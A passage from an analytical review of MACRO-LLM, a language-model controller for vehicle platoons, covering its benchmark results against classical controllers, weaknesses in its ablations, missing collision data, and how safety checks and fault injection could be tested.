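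If the first explanation is right, every run started at 22.5 m/s, the bottom of the range that Chu and colleagues used. The speed error varied by only 0.010 m/s between runs, which also suggests a fixed starting speed.

MACRO-LLM's Catch-up test may also have been easier than the original. In Chu and colleagues' version, the first vehicle starts at least 40 m too far back. Even at the maximum acceleration of 2.5 m/s² throughout, it needs 5.7 seconds to close that distance, which alone gives the platoon a gap error of at least 3 m for the run. MACRO-LLM's gap error was 1.237 m, so either its first vehicle started closer or the average leaves that vehicle out. Chen and colleagues do not give the starting gap.

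### Does the language model beat a formula?

Chen and colleagues also compared MACRO-LLM with four classical controllers, which they tuned for the task, and ran it on five other language models. The table shows both sets of results for Catch-up, ordered by gap error. PD is a PID controller without the term for accumulated past error.

| Controller | Gap error (m) | Speed error (m/s) | Gap spread (m) | Speed spread (m/s) |
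|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACRO-LLM, GPT-4o | 1.237 | 0.721 | 0.409 | 0.203 |
| Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) | 1.305 | 0.502 | 0.449 | 0.166 |
| MACRO-LLM, Llama-3.3-70B | 1.412 | 0.779 | 0.645 | 0.365 |
| CACC | 1.446 | 0.723 | 0.750 | 0.358 |
| PID | 1.467 | 0.508 | 0.726 | 0.153 |
| MACRO-LLM, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.528 | 0.553 | 0.611 | 0.190 |
| MACRO-LLM, Mistral-Small-3.2 | 1.891 | 0.784 | 0.997 | 0.326 |
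| PD | 1.894 | 1.149 | 1.084 | 0.562 |
| MACRO-LLM, GPT-4o-mini | 2.906 | 1.667 | 1.858 | 0.936 |
| MACRO-LLM, Qwen3-flash | 3.521 | 1.910 | 2.935 | 0.579 |

Only GPT-4o had a smaller gap error than the IDM, which dates from 2000. The difference is under 7 cm and may be due to chance. GPT-4o's five runs had a standard deviation of 0.068 m, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.15 to 1.32 m for its average gap error. This interval includes the IDM's 1.305 m. The IDM's advantage in speed error is clearer, because its 0.502 m/s is below GPT-4o's interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.87 m/s.

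Error differed far more between language models than between GPT-4o and the formula. Qwen3-flash's error was almost three times GPT-4o's in Catch-up and nearly eight times GPT-4o's in Slow-down (3.871 m against 0.496 m). A minute of driving costs $17.18 per vehicle with GPT-4o, $1.06 with GPT-4o-mini and $0.44 with Qwen3-flash, but both cheaper models had larger gap errors than all four classical controllers.

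For keeping a single lane of vehicles evenly spaced, these results give no good reason to accept a language model's cost, delay and new kinds of error. Chen and colleagues describe the result as competitive, but not the best on every measure. A fairer argument for the language model is that it needed no parameter tuning for this task and might cope with situations for which nobody has written a formula. Catch-up does not test that ability, and the classical controllers have no published Slow-down results.

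### An ablation that removes too much

Chen and colleagues ran ablation tests on the platoon task, removing parts of the system to find out what each contributes. Removing the CoProposer, the module that contains the rollout and the feasibility check, raised the gap error 8.9-fold, to about 11 m, and the gap spread 20.1-fold, to about 8 m. Removing the Negotiator, which settles conflicts between vehicles, raised the gap error 5.9-fold. Removing the Introspector, which revises the strategy after a bad step, raised it about 1.9-fold.

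Removing the CoProposer removes more than the check, so the first result does not show that the check caused the improvement. The CoProposer also generates the vehicle's first proposal and its recommendations to neighbours, and it gives the Negotiator rollout scores as a measure of confidence in each proposal. Results from the rival systems suggest that the check accounts for only part of the effect. LAMEN, ChatEval and ToM-Belief ran on the same model without MACRO-LLM's rollout check, and their Catch-up gap errors were between 1.9 and 5.5 m, far below 11 m.

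A narrower ablation would keep the proposals and delete only the prompt's instructions to simulate two steps, test the result and try again. The Negotiator would then need substitute scores, such as equal confidence in every proposal. Another version, with the check restored but the same equal scores, would separate the effect of the check from the effect of changing the scores.

An average gap error of 11 m could mean long gaps, collisions or both. Chen and colleagues do not report a collision count for this version, where it would have been most informative.

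### The missing safety figures

They do not give a collision count for the complete system either, nor the smallest gap between vehicles in any run. Both are easy to extract from a simulator that records every vehicle's position. Chu and colleagues counted collisions on the original task in 2020.

Half-second steps are short enough for this. The gap can dip between two recorded values, but if one vehicle brakes at 2.5 m/s² while the other accelerates equally hard, the dip is at most 16 cm. *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis* (2025) applies the same idea more generally, estimating the smallest distance between any two neighbours in a ten-vehicle platoon that is losing radio messages, with a guaranteed limit on the error from the time steps.

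Near misses are more common than collisions, so they reveal problems sooner. One standard measure is the time to collision. Another is the braking needed to avoid a collision:

deceleration needed = (closing speed)² / (2 × gap)

In the earlier example of a follower at 25 m/s, 20 m behind a predecessor at 15 m/s, the time to collision is 2 seconds and the deceleration needed is 2.5 m/s². The deceleration needed is the better measure for this task because it can be compared directly with the braking limit. Other platooning research already reports time to collision. *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic* (2026) tested trained controllers in 100 episodes per setting and reports no collisions and a time to collision that never fell below 2 seconds.

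Evaluating the check itself requires measuring how often it accepts unsafe actions, how often it blocks safe ones, and how often all ten attempts fail and the vehicle has to use its fallback. Without these figures, a smooth run could mean that the check caught many dangerous proposals or that the model made none.

### How little five runs can prove

Suppose MACRO-LLM had no collisions in its five runs of a scenario. If the true probability of a collision in a run is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁵, which stays above 5% until p reaches 45%. At 95% confidence, five runs without a collision therefore can't rule out a controller that crashes in almost half of its runs.

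With many clean runs, the upper limit on the collision rate is close to 3 divided by the number of runs. It takes 299 clean runs to show that fewer than 1% of runs end in a collision, and 2,995 to show that fewer than 0.1% do. An eight-vehicle run with GPT-4o costs about $137, so 299 runs would cost about $41,000. Even a 1% rate would mean one collision for every 100 minutes of driving. The limit would also apply only to the scenario tested.

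The small variation between MACRO-LLM's runs doesn't strengthen this evidence much. A controller can score almost the same in every ordinary run and still fail badly in a rare one, for example when the model confuses the vehicle in front with the one behind.

### Testing the check on its own

Testing the check directly is much cheaper than waiting for collisions. A tester could generate thousands of traffic situations, collect the language model's proposed accelerations and have three judges assess each one:

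1. The language model decides whether the action passes, as it does now.
2. An exact simulator applies the same limits to the same two steps.
3. The simulator continues until both vehicles stop, with the predecessor braking fully from the start and the follower braking fully after its first step.

If the language model approves an action that fails the exact two-step test, it has misread the situation or miscalculated. If an action passes the two-step test but fails the full test, the two-step horizon is too short. These faults need different remedies, but MACRO-LLM's published results cannot distinguish between them.

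At the reported prices, a GPT-4o call costs about two cents, so testing the check on 3,000 unsafe proposals would cost about $60. If the check rejected all of them, that would put its false acceptance rate below 0.1% for that mix of situations. Most of the proposals should come from the model itself, because when checking it may miss the same mistakes it makes when proposing.

Test results also depend on which situations are included. If the strongest safe acceleration is 1.4 m/s², proposals of 1.3 and 1.5 m/s² are much harder for the check to classify correctly than a proposal to brake fully. Because any check would score well on a test full of easy cases, testers should report error rates by distance from the safety limit.

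The next stage is to drive complete runs from the same starting states, switching off each safeguard in turn. The versions would include the model's proposals alone, the proposals with the model's own check, and the proposals with an exact check. A tester needs about 430 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the collision rate from 10% to 5%.

### What happens when researchers switch a check off

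Several recent studies have done part of this for single cars. The clearest result comes from *Mosaic* (2026), which combines a rule-based planner with a learned one and uses no language model. A verifier rejects any path on which it predicts an at-fault collision, and the car brakes if the verifier rejects both planners' paths. Switching off the verifier while keeping both planners raised the number of at-fault collisions from 16 to 40.

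Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Reason–Imagine–Act*, ran a similar comparison with a language model that chooses a manoeuvre, such as slowing down or changing lane. A learned world model then predicts the next second or so for several versions of that manoeuvre, from gentle to hard, and a formula selects the one with the lowest risk. In 1,000 simulated trips, there were four collisions without the check and two with it. This is very little evidence of greater safety, because six collisions would be split at least that unevenly between the two conditions about 69% of the time even if the check had no effect. The effect on progress is much clearer, as cars completed 80% of their routes on average with the check and 61% without it.

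*Towards Safe and Robust Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) is the study closest to platooning. A trained policy chooses manoeuvres for a platoon on a three-lane motorway, and a "twin world" simulates each decision several steps ahead. If the simulation predicts a conflict, the system switches to the alternative with the largest safety margin. When an accident blocked the road, a plain learned controller collided in 19% of runs and the checked one in none. The checked platoon still came within 1.58 seconds of a collision, a near miss that the collision rate does not count.

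The check did less well in unfamiliar traffic. After training in light traffic, the checked platoon collided in 37% of runs in dense traffic, and the plain controller collided in every run. The test also favoured the check, because the twin world predicted human drivers with the same two formulas that controlled them in the simulator. Real drivers follow neither formula, so predictions would be worse on a road.

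A verifier's strictness also needs testing. In tests on 34 simulated routes, *AutoAgent0* (2026) varied the score that a proposed action needed to pass a verifier. The most lenient setting led to about six collisions and four timeouts, compared with two of each at the default setting. Stricter settings could reduce collisions further but leave more cars stalled. A high rejection rate doesn't prove that a verifier is strict. The lenient verifier rejected 1.8% of proposals and the default 1.1%, possibly because a car that gets into trouble makes more proposals that even a lenient check must reject.

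*GuardAD* (2026) shows why false alarms need counting as well. It adds a guard to DriveLM, a driving model that takes images and text, and tests it on recordings of a pedestrian running into the lane. The collision rate over 20 trials was 65% without the guard and 40% with it, compared with 35% for an experienced human driver. But a trial counted as a collision only if neither the model nor the guard called for a stop in time, so a guard that always called for a stop would have a collision rate of zero.

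### Broken radios and real hardware

All of these tests assume that most of the system works. In fault injection, testers deliberately break parts of it, for example by delaying messages or adding false sensor readings. *DURA-CPS* (Srinivasan, Patapati and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to test a car directed through an intersection by a small Llama model. The software adds nonexistent obstacles or makes another car's path look more dangerous than it is. A monitor flags unsafe decisions, and the simulator records collisions for comparison.

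When the geometric checks find a danger, an emergency brake takes over. If no collision follows, the alarm may have been false or the brake may have prevented a crash. A platoon test should resolve this ambiguity by repeating the run with the brake disabled. Each of the six scenarios ran only 15 times, and a scenario with no collisions in 15 runs could still have a true collision rate of up to 18%.

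For platoons, much of the necessary software already exists. *PlatoonSAFE*, by Hasan, Gorospe and colleagues, presents an open-source simulator that models traffic, vehicle motion and the radio network together. Vehicles in the simulator can lose messages at different times, and a manager responds by changing the controller or widening the gap. The simulator also includes several emergency-braking strategies. Hasan and colleagues argue that cruising and emergency braking should be tested together, because radio delays that begin while the platoon cruises can continue when it has to stop.

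Tests of a language-model platoon need some additional faults. Just as the predecessor brakes at 2.5 m/s², the tester could swap the front and rear gaps in the model's input, delay the model's answer, or replace a neighbour's proposal with an old one. The exact simulator would show whether each fault made the chosen action unsafe, and the run would show whether the fallback prevented a collision.

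The next step is hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which the controller runs on the kind of computer a vehicle would carry while a simulator supplies the traffic and responds to its commands in real time. In such a test, Xu and colleagues' system took an average of 6 milliseconds per decision. They describe two manoeuvres, one around a multi-vehicle crash and one after the lead vehicle braked at 5 m/s², which are too few to estimate a collision rate. Testing MACRO-LLM this way would reveal the delay that is missed when the simulator is paused, and the test should record the slowest response as well as the average.

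Tests with small vehicles can then add real sensors, motors and tyres. *Design and Realization of a Benchmarking Testbed for Evaluating Autonomous Platooning Algorithms* (2023) describes how Shaham, Ranjan and colleagues drove four one-tenth-scale cars around an indoor track with a target spacing of 1 m. They ran each of three conventional controllers ten times and published confidence intervals for the errors. The simplest controller performed reasonably on the track, but in a simulation with 100 followers its performance quickly worsened down the line. Tests with a few small cars therefore cannot replace simulations of long platoons. But small cars do little damage when they crash, so researchers could use them to test a language model with its safety check switched off.
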